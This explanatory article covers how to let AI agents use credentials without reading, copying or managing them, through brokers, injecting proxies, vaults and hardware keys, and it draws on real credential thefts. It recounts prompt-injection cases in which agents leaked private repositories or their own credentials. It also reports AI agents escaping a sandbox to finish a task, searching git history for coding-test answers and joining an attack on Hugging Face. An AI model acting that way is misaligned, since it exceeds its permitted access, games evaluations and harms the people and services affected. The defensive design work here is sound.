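# Hardware-bound, automatically rotating credentials that an AI agent can use but not read, copy or manage

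## What a credential lets an agent do, and which powers can be taken away

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads files, runs commands and calls web services, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, open a repository (the store of a project's source code and its history), write a fix, run the tests and push the change to a hosting service such as GitHub. An agent needs credentials for this work because hosting services, databases and cloud platforms refuse requests without them. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request has permission, such as a password, a long random string or a digital signature. Developers have mostly shared their own credentials with their agents, usually in files and settings that the agent and most other software on the same machine can read.

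Suppose an agent fixes bugs in one GitHub repository and reads one cloud database to diagnose faults that customers report. It must push changes to the repository and run read-only queries on the database. It can do both without knowing a password, holding one that would work on another computer, or deciding how long its access lasts.

### The agent and what surrounds it

In everyday speech "agent" means the whole product, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it that way, as a hybrid of AI models and conventional software. A narrower definition works better for credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent credentials that its author has not yet fully built, defines the agent as the model-driven process and everything that process starts. When an agent runs a test suite, for example, it launches other programs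 that inherit its access, and the safeguards inside the model do not monitor what those programs do.

The harness is outside that line. It is the ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and owns its network connections. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and parts of the network it can reach. The issuer is the service that creates, renews and revokes credentials. For the example agent, GitHub issues the repository token and the cloud platform issues the database login.

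Whether a safeguard runs inside or outside the agent matters a good deal. Ganesan's review of recent incidents includes coding agents whose protections ran inside the agent, where the contents of a repository could switch them off. An instruction to the model never to reveal its key is the same kind of protection.

### Bearer tokens and proof by private key

Most agents today use bearer tokens, credentials that work for anyone who holds a copy. The service accepts any string that matches its records. It cannot distinguish between a string sent from the developer's laptop and one sent from a thief's server. GitHub's personal access tokens are bearer tokens, as are most API keys, the strings that programs send to web services to identify an account.

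To prove its identity with a private key, a program first generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to the service. At each login, the service sends a challenge, a random value it has never used before. The program signs the challenge with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key or the signatures, so an eavesdropper obtains only a signature that won't work for a later login.

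Passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or a PIN, use this exchange. The browser adds the site's identity to what the device signs, so a signature made for one site fails at any other. Ganesan notes that an agent cannot use passkeys as they stand because each use requires a human gesture. A key-bound token applies part of this idea in software, since the service accepts the token only with a fresh signature from a particular private key.

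However, a private key in an ordinary file is still readable, and thieves steal such files along with other data. The gain depends on where the key is stored, so designs for agents favour non-exportable private keys, which a chip will use on request but never release.

### Four powers over one credential

Someone who holds a credential in the ordinary way can use, read and copy it, and may also be able to manage it. Using it means making a request that a service accepts because of the credential. Reading it means seeing the secret itself. Copying it here means moving it to another machine and having it work there. Managing it means creating further credentials, renewing or revoking them, or expanding what they permit.

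The example agent needs only to use its credentials. It gets the other powers too because programs usually receive secrets through environment variables. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The program normally passes it on to every process it launches, and any of those processes can print it.

Anyone who can read a bearer token can also copy it and use it elsewhere. An agent may read the full text of a key-bound token, and a thief may steal that text, but the copy fails on a machine that cannot produce the matching signatures.

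The power to manage credentials is easier to overlook because it is often included in a credential's ordinary permissions. A cloud login that can edit access rules can also create more logins. iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack in which, according to the security firm Aikido, someone used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a secret-stealing script that ran in at least 1,806 repositories. The script stole temporary identity tokens, among other secrets. The attacker could exchange these tokens for cloud sessions, then use the sessions to create permanent Amazon keys or rewrite the rules on whom the cloud account trusts. The new keys and rules could keep working after the owner had revoked the original tokens.

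| Arrangement | Use | Read | Copy elsewhere | Manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the key's permissions allow it |
| Injecting proxy, which adds the key after a request has left the sandbox | Yes | No | No | As above, unless the proxy blocks such requests |
| Non-exportable private key | Yes | No | No | If the key's permissions allow it |
| Key-bound token | Yes | Often | The copy fails without the key | If the token's permissions allow it |
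| Short lifetime with automatic rotation (regular replacement) | Yes | Yes | Until the copy expires | If the token's permissions allow it |
| Issue, scope and revocation in other hands | Yes | No change | No change | No |

The mechanisms cover different columns, so a serious design combines several. For instance, a non-exportable key does little good if the agent uses it to obtain an ordinary bearer token, which the agent can read and copy. The column for use is "Yes" in every row because the agent needs to use its credential to do its job. As a result, anyone who can steer the agent can still use its access.

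### Who might abuse the access

An attacker may never touch the machine at all and simply write something that the agent will read. Prompt injection is text, met in the course of the agent's work, that steers it into following someone else's instructions. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker cannot address the agent and plants the instructions in a web page or document instead. The example agent reads bug reports, and on a public repository any stranger can file one. Ganesan recounts a case from 2025 in which a malicious report in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Nobody stole a token there. The agent used its own, which happened to cover every repository the user could reach. (Security engineers have an old name for a program that lends its authority to the wrong party in this way, the confused deputy.)

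Malicious code on the same machine can steal a secret without tricking the model. Software projects often install hundreds of packages written by strangers, and a package can run a script during installation with all the rights of the user's account. That script can read a secret stored in a file or an environment variable.

A hostile server can act only after the agent contacts it, perhaps because a planted instruction gave the agent its address. If the agent sends it a bearer token meant for GitHub, the server's operator can use that token at GitHub. A signature bound to the hostile site's name would not work at GitHub.

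The agent itself may also exceed its permissions in pursuing its task, with no outsider involved. In an independent report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how OpenAI's agents joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. Ganesan's list of adversaries omits this case. It includes an attacker who controls the software image of a cloud sandbox, and it excludes anyone with administrator rights on the developer's machine. But the design treats the agent as untrusted throughout, which gives keys much the same protection as if the case were listed, because a secret kept out of the agent's reach stays there whatever led the agent to look for it.

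### How common readable secrets are

Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data through small programs called MCP servers. A server needs credentials to query a database or open a pull request (a proposed change to a repository). *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, found that most servers took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often filled in from a configuration file. The official servers for GitLab and for Postgres, a widely used database, did this.

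Skverer (2025) surveyed how MCP servers handle credentials in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a report for the security company Astrix. A language model read the README, or introductory page, of each of 5,205 GitHub repositories. About 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static secrets, meaning long-lived API keys or personal access tokens that people rarely replace. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited, short-lived access. Among servers that took an API key, 79% got it from an environment variable.

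These figures are rough. A README describes how its author expects people to set up a server, which may differ from what they do. Around 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages are probably based on roughly 3,600 servers, although the survey does not state the number. Skverer also warns that the model's judgement of whether a server needs credentials at all is the one most likely to be wrong, and Astrix has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells products for managing credentials. The main contrast still holds. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4% of servers, but even if all of those used OAuth, static secrets would still be more common, by 53% to 35%.

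GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers secrets that people publish by accident. GitGuardian, whose business is finding them, counted 28,649,024 new ones in public GitHub commits (recorded changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Leaked credentials for AI services rose faster than the total, by 81% to 1,275,105. MCP configuration files held 24,008 unique secrets. Postgres connection strings, which the example agent would use for its database, made up 14% of those in the company's breakdown.

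Agents also write some of the code that leaks secrets. Across 2025, GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, though the gap had closed by December. A more persistent problem is that published secrets keep working. Of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% were still valid when it retested them in January 2026.

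### Three thefts

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated checks on GitHub and stole the token that the Nx team used to publish on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner stresses in *S1ngularity*, the team's own account, that the token let the attacker bypass the publishing process without breaching it. Malicious versions of Nx stayed on npm for four hours. On each machine that installed one, a script gathered credentials and posted them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

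GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 distinct credentials from developer machines in 1,079 public repositories. Some victims had several repositories, so the number of repositories is not the number of machines. About half the credentials still worked when the company checked.

The malware also tried to use the victims' own AI coding tools to find sensitive files. This attracted most of the attention at the time, but ordinary code that read tokens and environment variables did most of the damage. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases, partly because some models refused, and that 20,000 stolen files yielded fewer than 100 valid secrets.

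GitHub took down the repositories containing the stolen secrets, but this did not invalidate the secrets. Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. In the meantime, the attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found another 82,901 secrets in them.

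The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared a few weeks later, repeated the same sequence from one developer to the next. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the worm searches a developer's machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, logs in to npm as that developer, inserts itself into the developer's other packages and publishes them. It then steals tokens from the next person who installs one of those packages. It had compromised more than 500 packages by September 2025. A second wave in November reached almost 500, according to NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports at least 868 for a variant in 2026.

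The data stolen in the second wave is the best evidence so far of what an ordinary development machine holds. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated build servers, and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build outputs and tool caches, so deleting a key from one configuration file would leave the other copies. GitGuardian thinks its count is low because the malware did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

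After its own theft, the Nx team replaced stored npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry verifies the identity of a project's build pipeline before accepting a release from it. This removes the long-lived secret from the disk, but it does not stop malicious code inside the build from reading whatever the build holds. Akamai reported that in a later wave, attackers who had not previously stolen an npm token got their code into the TanStack project's release process, took tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for npm publishing credentials.

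Sandboxes have a similar gap. On 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious release of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) links the malware to Shai-Hulud. The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the kit, on a workstation or build server outside the sandbox. It also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, in some circumstances, could wipe the victim's home directory if someone revoked one.

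The third theft began with a faulty login page rather than a malicious package. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a rented cloud server, behind a login page. The web application, largely written by AI, had a fault that silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach it. METR (2026) says that an intruder asked an agent for its API key and got it. The intruder also added an SSH key, a login credential for the server itself, and spent about three weeks running publicly available models on METR's account. The usage would have cost roughly $600,000 if the models' developer had not supplied it free.

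METR took a while to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge volumes of model output and produce many spurious errors. METR had free credit, so it received no bill, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on the key.

The agent needed to use that key to work, but it did not need to read it. If the agent had been unable to read the key, the question would not have revealed it, and the intruder could not have run up the usage from another machine. The added SSH key could still have let someone log in to the server and send requests through it for as long as it stayed up. METR would then have ended the abuse by shutting down that one machine, with no stolen copy of the agent's key left to revoke.

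## Keeping the secret outside the agent's environment

METR could have kept its API key off the server where the agent ran. Another program that the agent couldn't access could have held the key and added it to each outgoing request. A program that holds and uses credentials for an agent in this way is called a broker, and the most common kind is the injecting proxy.

### ssh-agent and factotum

Brokers are much older than AI agents. SSH is the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and its helper ssh-agent (which contains no AI) keeps the user's private keys in its own memory. When another program needs to log in to a server, it sends the server's challenge to ssh-agent, which signs it and returns the signature but never the key.

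*Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to a user's passwords as well as keys. Plan 9 was a research operating system from Bell Labs. Its broker, factotum, carried out the whole login exchange for mail clients, file servers and other programs. One of the main reasons for putting the security code in a single program was that a broken protocol could then be fixed without rebuilding every application that used it.

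Factotum stored each secret with a description of where it belonged, such as a protocol, a server and a user name. When a mail client needed to log in, factotum found the key that matched the server and completed the login. The designers changed the operating system so that the user's other programs could not read factotum's memory and the machine never copied it to disk. Factotum gave a program a password only if the owner had marked that password for one of the old protocols that send the password itself.

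Cox and colleagues recognised that an intruder who took over a process on the machine could still use factotum to log in with keys the intruder could not read. For the most valuable keys, such as a bank account key, the user could require factotum to ask for confirmation on the screen before each use.

Developers face the same problem when they let a remote machine use a broker on their own computer. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) describes giving an agent on a remote server a GitHub token with limited scope, then asking it to clone an unrelated private repository. The error message showed that git had tried to reach a socket (a local connection point) through which Huang's code editor, VS Code, supplies the developer's own GitHub login when it is connected to the server. The attempt failed because VS Code was not connected at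 the time.

### One request through an injecting proxy

Docker, which makes software for isolating programs from each other, offers sandboxes for coding agents with an injecting proxy on the developer's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this setup in detail. Suppose the example agent is working in such a sandbox and needs to open a pull request on GitHub.

1. The agent's tool builds the request with a placeholder where the token belongs. GitHub's command-line tool checks for a token before it will work, so Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, which describes the same pattern for Google's Gemini agents, sets the token to the word "dummy". The request holds no secret at this point. The sandbox must nevertheless keep the agent away from the proxy's memory and stored secrets.

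2. The proxy ends the encrypted connection. Ordinarily only GitHub could decrypt the request. The proxy instead presents its own certificate in GitHub's name, and the sandbox accepts it because whoever set up the sandbox told it to trust the proxy's certificates. The user must therefore trust the proxy with everything the agent sends through it, including source code. Pluto Security, a company that probed Anthropic's hosted agents from inside the sandbox, notes that Anthropic can see the content of outbound requests for this reason.

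3. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. Docker's built-in rule for GitHub lists six domains, including github.com and api.github.com. The rule's author must have listed only hosts that should receive the token. The proxy must also check the host to which it will really connect. If it relied on a host name that the agent had written inside the request, the agent could write GitHub's name there and address the connection to another server.

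4. The proxy fetches the real token, writes it into the request's authorization header and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. It has to check GitHub's certificate as strictly as a browser would, or an impostor on the network could collect a working token.

5. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy to the agent. The secret stays hidden only if GitHub does not repeat it in the reply.

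A request that bypasses the proxy carries only the placeholder, so GitHub rejects it. Blocking other routes out of the sandbox therefore protects the user's data more than the GitHub token. Pluto Security tried several such routes in Anthropic's service and found them all blocked. The sandbox could not look up internet addresses, a firewall stopped direct connections, and the proxy required a signed token with each request. But the default settings let the agent reach almost any site through the proxy.

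The security of the real token depends on where the host keeps it. Docker uses the operating system's password store. On a Linux machine without one, it falls back to a file that any process with read permission can copy. The proxy can also obtain a secret by running a command on the host, and Docker warns users to keep any helper program the command uses outside folders that the sandbox can write to. An agent that could edit the helper could run its own code on the host, where the secrets are kept.

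For GitHub, Docker's instructions use a command that fetches the developer's existing GitHub login, which may cover every repository the developer can reach.

### Brokers that carry out the action

An injecting proxy lets the agent compose almost any request to an approved host. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a stricter broker that accepts only actions of a defined form and carries them out itself. The agent first asks for permission to perform one kind of action. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle, a reference it must include in each request for that action.

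For a web request, the permission fixes the method, the host, the path and the structure of the data. The broker checks each request against the permission before using the secret and rejects any that do not match. It also refuses authorization headers that the agent supplies. For SSH, the broker runs the command on a named server under a named user account. The command must match an approved template, and the broker limits the number of arguments and the length of the output. It also compares the server's key with a stored copy, so an impostor server with the same name fails the check.

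The handle works only in the session for which the broker issued it. The broker checks with the operating system which process is calling, so a process cannot simply claim to be another. Each call must also carry a higher sequence number than the last, a random value that has not been used before and a recent timestamp, so the broker rejects a recorded call if someone sends it again.

Jin and colleagues chose not to let the agent use ssh-agent because they considered its signing service too hard to limit. Docker, by contrast, turns on ssh-agent forwarding by default, although its newest kits (packages that describe an agent and the services it needs) must request it. Forwarding works with existing tools, whereas CapSeal's method requires developers to change how they work and somebody to define each permitted action in advance. Defining every action beforehand would be reasonable for the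 example agent's read-only query, but awkward for an agent exploring an unfamiliar system.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype in Rust with an adapter for MCP. Their abstract describes only an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports some runs with scripted prompts against local servers. In the web tests, two comparison systems that gave the secret directly to the agent revealed it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. This is close to a check that the software works as designed, since the agent behind CapSeal had no key to reveal. None of the systems leaked a key in the SSH tests.

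The experiment cannot show whether CapSeal's restrictions prevent misuse of a secret that the agent cannot read, because no system performed an unauthorised action, including the two without CapSeal's checks. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% for each rate of unauthorised actions, which corresponds to about 100 trials per case. CapSeal added little delay. A typical web request took 0.31 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.16 without it.

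The paper leaves attacks through poisoned MCP tool descriptions to an extension experiment. It describes running the broker inside a hardware-protected enclave, but the prototype has no hardware-backed storage for secrets. The team also did not fully test SSH against real remote hosts.

### Vaults and Anthropic's Managed Agents

The broker can also sit between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool on an MCP server, a proxy fetches the token the call needs from a vault, a protected store of credentials. The proxy receives the call directly, so it does not have to intercept encrypted traffic from the sandbox.

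Anthropic uses this design in Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude models as agents on Anthropic's computers. In the original version, the code Claude generated ran in the same container, or isolated environment, as the harness and the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could therefore obtain the credentials just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

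Anthropic's engineers moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for MCP tools in a vault. Claude now calls these tools through a proxy, which receives a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses this token to find the right credential in the vault and then calls the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential.

Anthropic considered giving Claude tokens with narrow permissions, but objected that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Whoever sets the permissions has to foresee every way a model might use them, which gets harder as models improve. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's git history for the answers to a coding test.

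The argument against relying on narrow scope alone is sound, but narrow scope is still necessary because the agent can use a token's permissions through the vault. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki points out that the vault cannot reduce those permissions. To prevent an agent from writing to the messaging service Slack, the token's owner must leave out the write permission when creating the token or block the tools that write.

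Pluto Security reports that vault credentials never entered the sandbox. Environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) were readable there, so the vault does not protect a secret that a developer puts in one of them.

The vault also does not restrict users to their own credentials. As hi120ki explains, anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session with any credential stored there. For example, Bob can select Alice's vault, and his agent can read and change her documents with her permissions. Anthropic's console shows a warning about this. hi120ki's solution is to reserve the console for administrators and give everyone else a separate page where they can register only their own credentials.

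### Credentials attached at setup

Anthropic describes a different method for git. While preparing the sandbox, the service uses the repository's access token to clone the repository and wires the token "into the local git remote". The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

Git saves a repository's address, called a remote, in a configuration file inside the clone. Developers often put the token in that address. Any process in the sandbox can then print the token with a single command, even if the agent never needs to handle it. Anthropic's description does not rule this out.

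*Managed Agents*, a reference file that appears to be Anthropic's own but circulates in an npm package, states that the GitHub token never enters the container and that a git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's official documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, explains how to supply the token and replace it during a session, but not where the service keeps it. hi120ki concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach the token, but also describes it as embedded in the git remote. Both can be true only if the remote points to a proxy that holds the token.

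The description of a proxy is the most specific and probably matches the current service. It would also explain why a token can be replaced while the agent is working, although other designs could allow that too. A customer can check by attaching a repository with a disposable token, then searching for that token in the clone's configuration, git's credential helpers and the environment.

A flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows why the token's location matters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes work by Phantom Labs, BeyondTrust's research arm. Codex cloned repositories inside containers that held short-lived GitHub tokens. Its setup process did not properly check branch names, so a specially written name could run commands in the container and extract the token.

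The attack did not need to deceive a language model. Someone with access to a shared repository could plant such a name and target several users who worked on the project. The tokens' short lifetime would have limited how long a thief could use them, but a script can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. OpenAI fixed the input checks, reduced the tokens' exposure inside containers and further limited their scope and lifetime.

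Docker lets a kit request some credentials for installation only. Before the agent starts, the proxy stops adding credentials to requests for the associated domains, unless the agent will need a credential for the same domain.

### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vault of this kind keeps its secrets. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested, Corvic Security Vault. They ran the tests on 27 September 2026 in their own tenant, the company's private area of the service, using connections they had set up there.

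The vault holds the credential for each connection and adds it to requests to one specified host. The team ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a connection to GitHub and the other to FRED, an online database of economic statistics. They set the expected result of each security check in advance, and all 16 scored checks gave the expected result.

| What the team checked | Checks passed |
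|---|---|
| Credential added only for the specified host | 5 of 5 |
| No credential in environment variables | 2 of 2 |
| No credential in the files examined | 2 of 2 |
| No credential sent to unrelated services | 2 of 2 |
| Credential not visible to the calling code | 2 of 2 |
| No access to the cloud platform's own login service | 2 of 2 |
| Authorised request succeeds | 1 of 1 |

In the GitHub experiment, code with no token made a request, and GitHub treated it as coming from an authenticated user. The code's copy of the request had no authorization header, so the vault must have added the header later. The team also sent requests to public services that repeat whatever they receive, and none returned the credential.

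The FRED connection never worked because the vault placed the key in an authorization header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration error and did not count it among the security checks. It still weakens the checks that used that connection, but not the GitHub results. Without one successful request to FRED, a clean reply from an unrelated service might mean only that the vault was adding no working credential anywhere.

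The public services that repeat requests were not approved destinations for either credential, so requests to them tested only whether the vault would send a secret to the wrong host. The team did not test whether an approved host could return a secret to the agent. They also did not test redirects, the renewal of login tokens or an approved host under an attacker's control. The results support only the claim that, in this configuration, the vault hid one working GitHub credential from the places the team searched.

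### How a hidden secret can still escape

Some services repeat part of a failed request in their error messages. If that part contains the authorization header, an injecting proxy may deliver the secret to the agent. Docker's proxy searches replies for custom secrets, which users define for services without a built-in rule, and masks them in their original form and in three common encodings. It also refuses partial replies, which could otherwise let an agent collect a secret in pieces. Docker acknowledges that the filter can miss a secret that a service has split across several fields. The filter also does not inspect WebSocket messages or cover secrets for built-in services such as GitHub.

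The request can cause a similar leak. According to an earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder wherever it appeared in a request to an approved host. If that host publishes user comments, an agent could post one containing the placeholder. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real secret, and anyone could then read it. According to the current version, the proxy replaces placeholders only in specified headers.

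If a rule covers too many destinations, the secret can go directly to an attacker. Docker allows a rule to cover every subdomain of a site. This is dangerous if the site's owner lets customers run their own servers on subdomains, or if a stranger gains control of an abandoned subdomain.

Even a precise rule can fail when a server replies with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. If the proxy returns the redirect to the agent, the agent makes a new request and the proxy checks the new destination. If the proxy follows the redirect itself and keeps the authorization header, it may give the secret to a host that nobody approved. Container registries, which store packaged software, create a related problem because they can send a client to another server to exchange its password for a token. Docker's proxy accepts an unfamiliar exchange server only if the user has approved its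 exact address, so even an extra slash at the end causes a refusal.

The proxy handles the secret in readable form, so its logs and crash reports may contain it. Kenney and colleagues recommend stripping these records of authorization headers, cookies and web addresses that contain secrets. They recommend keeping the connection's name and the proxy's decision, which investigators need to trace misuse. Docker normally hides error output from the command that fetches a secret, because that output may include sensitive data.

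Convenience settings create further exceptions. A Docker kit can be set to pass the real login token into the sandbox instead of a placeholder. The earlier documentation also warned that logging in from inside some third-party agents' sandboxes left the real token there. Factotum made the same compromise in its exception for plain passwords, because some software needed the actual secret.

The proxy also cannot read or change some protocols. Docker's proxy does not add credentials to unencrypted web requests. The example agent's Postgres login is harder to handle because Postgres has its own login exchange, with no web header to replace, so a broker must understand that protocol. Amazon's cloud platform typically requires a signature calculated over parts of each request, so a broker has to produce a new signature with the real key. Some programs also avoid the proxy by design. *The Upstream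 Proxy*, oldeucryptoboi's outside analysis of the cloud version of Claude Code, describes a list of destinations that bypass it. Developers who run into these gaps may put the real secret back in an environment variable to get the work done.

### The agent's own token, and the broker itself

A proxy that serves many sandboxes has to tell them apart, often by a token that the agent can read. Pluto Security's *inside claude managed agents* reports finding signed tokens in the sandbox's environment variables. If an outsider can reach the proxy and the proxy checks nothing else, a stolen token may be enough to make it add the real credentials to the outsider's requests. *Security*, the documentation for a small personal project that uses this design, claims that a leaked agent token is useless outside the project's cluster of machines, but that is true only while the proxy refuses connections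 from outside the cluster. CapSeal reduces the problem by tying each handle to a local connection.

A proxy on the same computer as the agent needs protection from the agent. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, blocks the agent from reading either Infisical's login token or the computer's password store. With either one, the agent might get the secrets without going through the proxy.

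The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's June 2024 disclosure that someone had accessed secrets stored for its hosted applications without authorisation. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials, although the disclosure did not show that the intruder had taken all of them. Jin and colleagues list LiteLLM among recent supply-chain compromises. Many developers use LiteLLM as a gateway to AI providers, and such a gateway may hold the keys for all those providers.

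One way to limit the damage from a compromised broker is to store less in it. For some connections in Claude Tag, a product in public beta, Anthropic lets customers use their own authorization server, which issues access tokens on request. Anthropic's proxy holds each token only until it expires and stores no long-lived credential for the customer's systems, so an intruder who controls the proxy could not steal one. The intruder could still use the current tokens and perhaps request more.

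Other brokers must keep long-lived private keys, which software has to load into memory to use. CapSeal's guarantees apply only if no attacker has administrator rights on the broker's machine, since such an attacker could read that memory. Cox and colleagues described a similar weakness in factotum. Someone could restart the computer with a debugger in place of the operating system and search the memory for keys, and the designers had found no satisfactory way to prevent this.

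## Keys that stay inside hardware

A broker doesn't need to load a private key into memory if a chip holds the key and does the signing. The broker sends the chip the data to sign and receives only the signature, so an intruder who copies all of the broker's memory won't find the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) argues that software alone cannot provide this protection.

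### Making a key and signing with it

Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either as a separate chip on the motherboard or as a function inside the main processor. When a program asks for a new key, the TPM creates a key pair using its own random number generator and returns the public key. The TPM has little permanent storage (about 64 kilobytes, according to Google's tpm-js guide), so it usually returns the private key too, in encrypted form.

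The encrypted keys form a tree. *ESAU* (2026), a design for checking the software on large groups of networked devices, describes a storage root key that the TPM derives from a secret seed and never reveals. The root key encrypts the keys below it, and those can encrypt others. A thief can copy an encrypted key from the disk, but only the original TPM can decrypt it. To sign data, a program loads the encrypted key into the TPM and receives a handle, a number that identifies the key. The program then sends the handle with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the data, and the TPM returns a signature.

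Security chips in phones and many laptops, such as Apple's Secure Enclave and the StrongBox hardware in some Android phones, do the same job for apps. The app gets a reference to its key, and that reference is useless on any other device.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device that many servers in a data centre can share. Banks and certificate authorities have used HSMs for decades. Programs usually reach them through PKCS#11, a standard set of function calls that also covers smart cards and USB tokens. Here too, the program uses a handle to refer to the key and never receives the key itself.

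Most cloud enclaves have no separate chip for customers' keys. Instead, the processor encrypts a region of memory, or all the memory of a virtual machine, so that the host's operating system cannot read it. Ordinary software inside that region generates the key and signs with it. The key sits in memory, so its safety depends on the processor's encryption. Alternatively, a key service outside the enclave can hold the key and release it only after checking what software the enclave is running. Ganesan's design for cloud agents does this, and each credential lasts for one task.

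### Attributes and usage policies

The program that creates a TPM key sets its attributes, which nobody can change later. Three of these attributes together show that no usable copy of the key exists outside the chip.

| Attribute | Effect |
|---|---|
| fixedParent | The key cannot move to another place in the tree of keys |
| fixedTPM | Neither the key nor any key above it can move to another TPM |
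| sensitiveDataOrigin | The TPM generated the private part itself |

Whether the device generated the key matters because TPMs and HSMs can also import keys. An imported key may be impossible to export afterward, but someone could have kept the original. Sambrook and Sovio therefore reserve their strongest guarantee for keys that the device generated.

The creator can also attach a policy that limits when the key works. The most useful policies for a broker refer to the software that started the machine. As a computer boots, each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM. The chip keeps the results in platform configuration registers. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client applications, gives their number as 24. A program cannot write a chosen value into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them, and Werling, Zahin and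 Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, state the rule as follows:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two inputs end to end. Each new value depends on every earlier measurement and on their order, so a machine that loads a different bootloader produces a different value. A policy lists the register values that the key's creator expects. When a program tries to use the key, the TPM compares the list with the registers and blocks the use if they differ.

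BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, protects its disk key this way. By default, its policy covers one register that records the settings for verifying boot software and another that must still be empty. Once Windows has the disk key, it extends the empty register, and software that runs later can no longer satisfy the policy. An operator could use the same method to give a broker its key early in the boot and deny it to everything that starts afterwards.

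A policy can be bypassed if the key's creator sets the wrong attributes. The userWithAuth attribute allows the key to be used with a password, which may be blank, even when the policy isn't satisfied. Clevis, a program that unlocks disks automatically, needs this attribute when it has no register policy to satisfy and should otherwise leave it off, as a patch in Fedora Linux shows.

Google's guide describes the TPM as a passive device that does not monitor the system and has only the information that other software sends it. Boot measurements normally end before anyone starts an agent, and the TPM's registers hold the same values whichever program tries to use the key. A policy can therefore stop someone from using the key after starting the machine with altered software, but it cannot distinguish the broker from a malicious package on a machine that started correctly. Legitimate firmware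 updates also change the measurements, so the operator may have to set the policy again after each one.

### Proving where a key lives

A public key looks the same whether its private key is in a chip or in a text file. A service that wants hardware protection needs evidence, and attestation supplies it. Ganesan follows the standard terms for the two sides. The attester produces evidence about its own state, and the verifier appraises it. With a TPM, registering a new key for the example agent could go like this:

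1. The service sends a nonce, the equivalent of a login challenge, so that an attacker cannot replay old evidence.

2. The broker has the TPM create a key for that service. It then asks the TPM for a signed statement that contains the new public key, its attributes and the nonce.

3. If the service also wants to know what software started the machine, the TPM produces a quote, a signed copy of selected register values with the same nonce.

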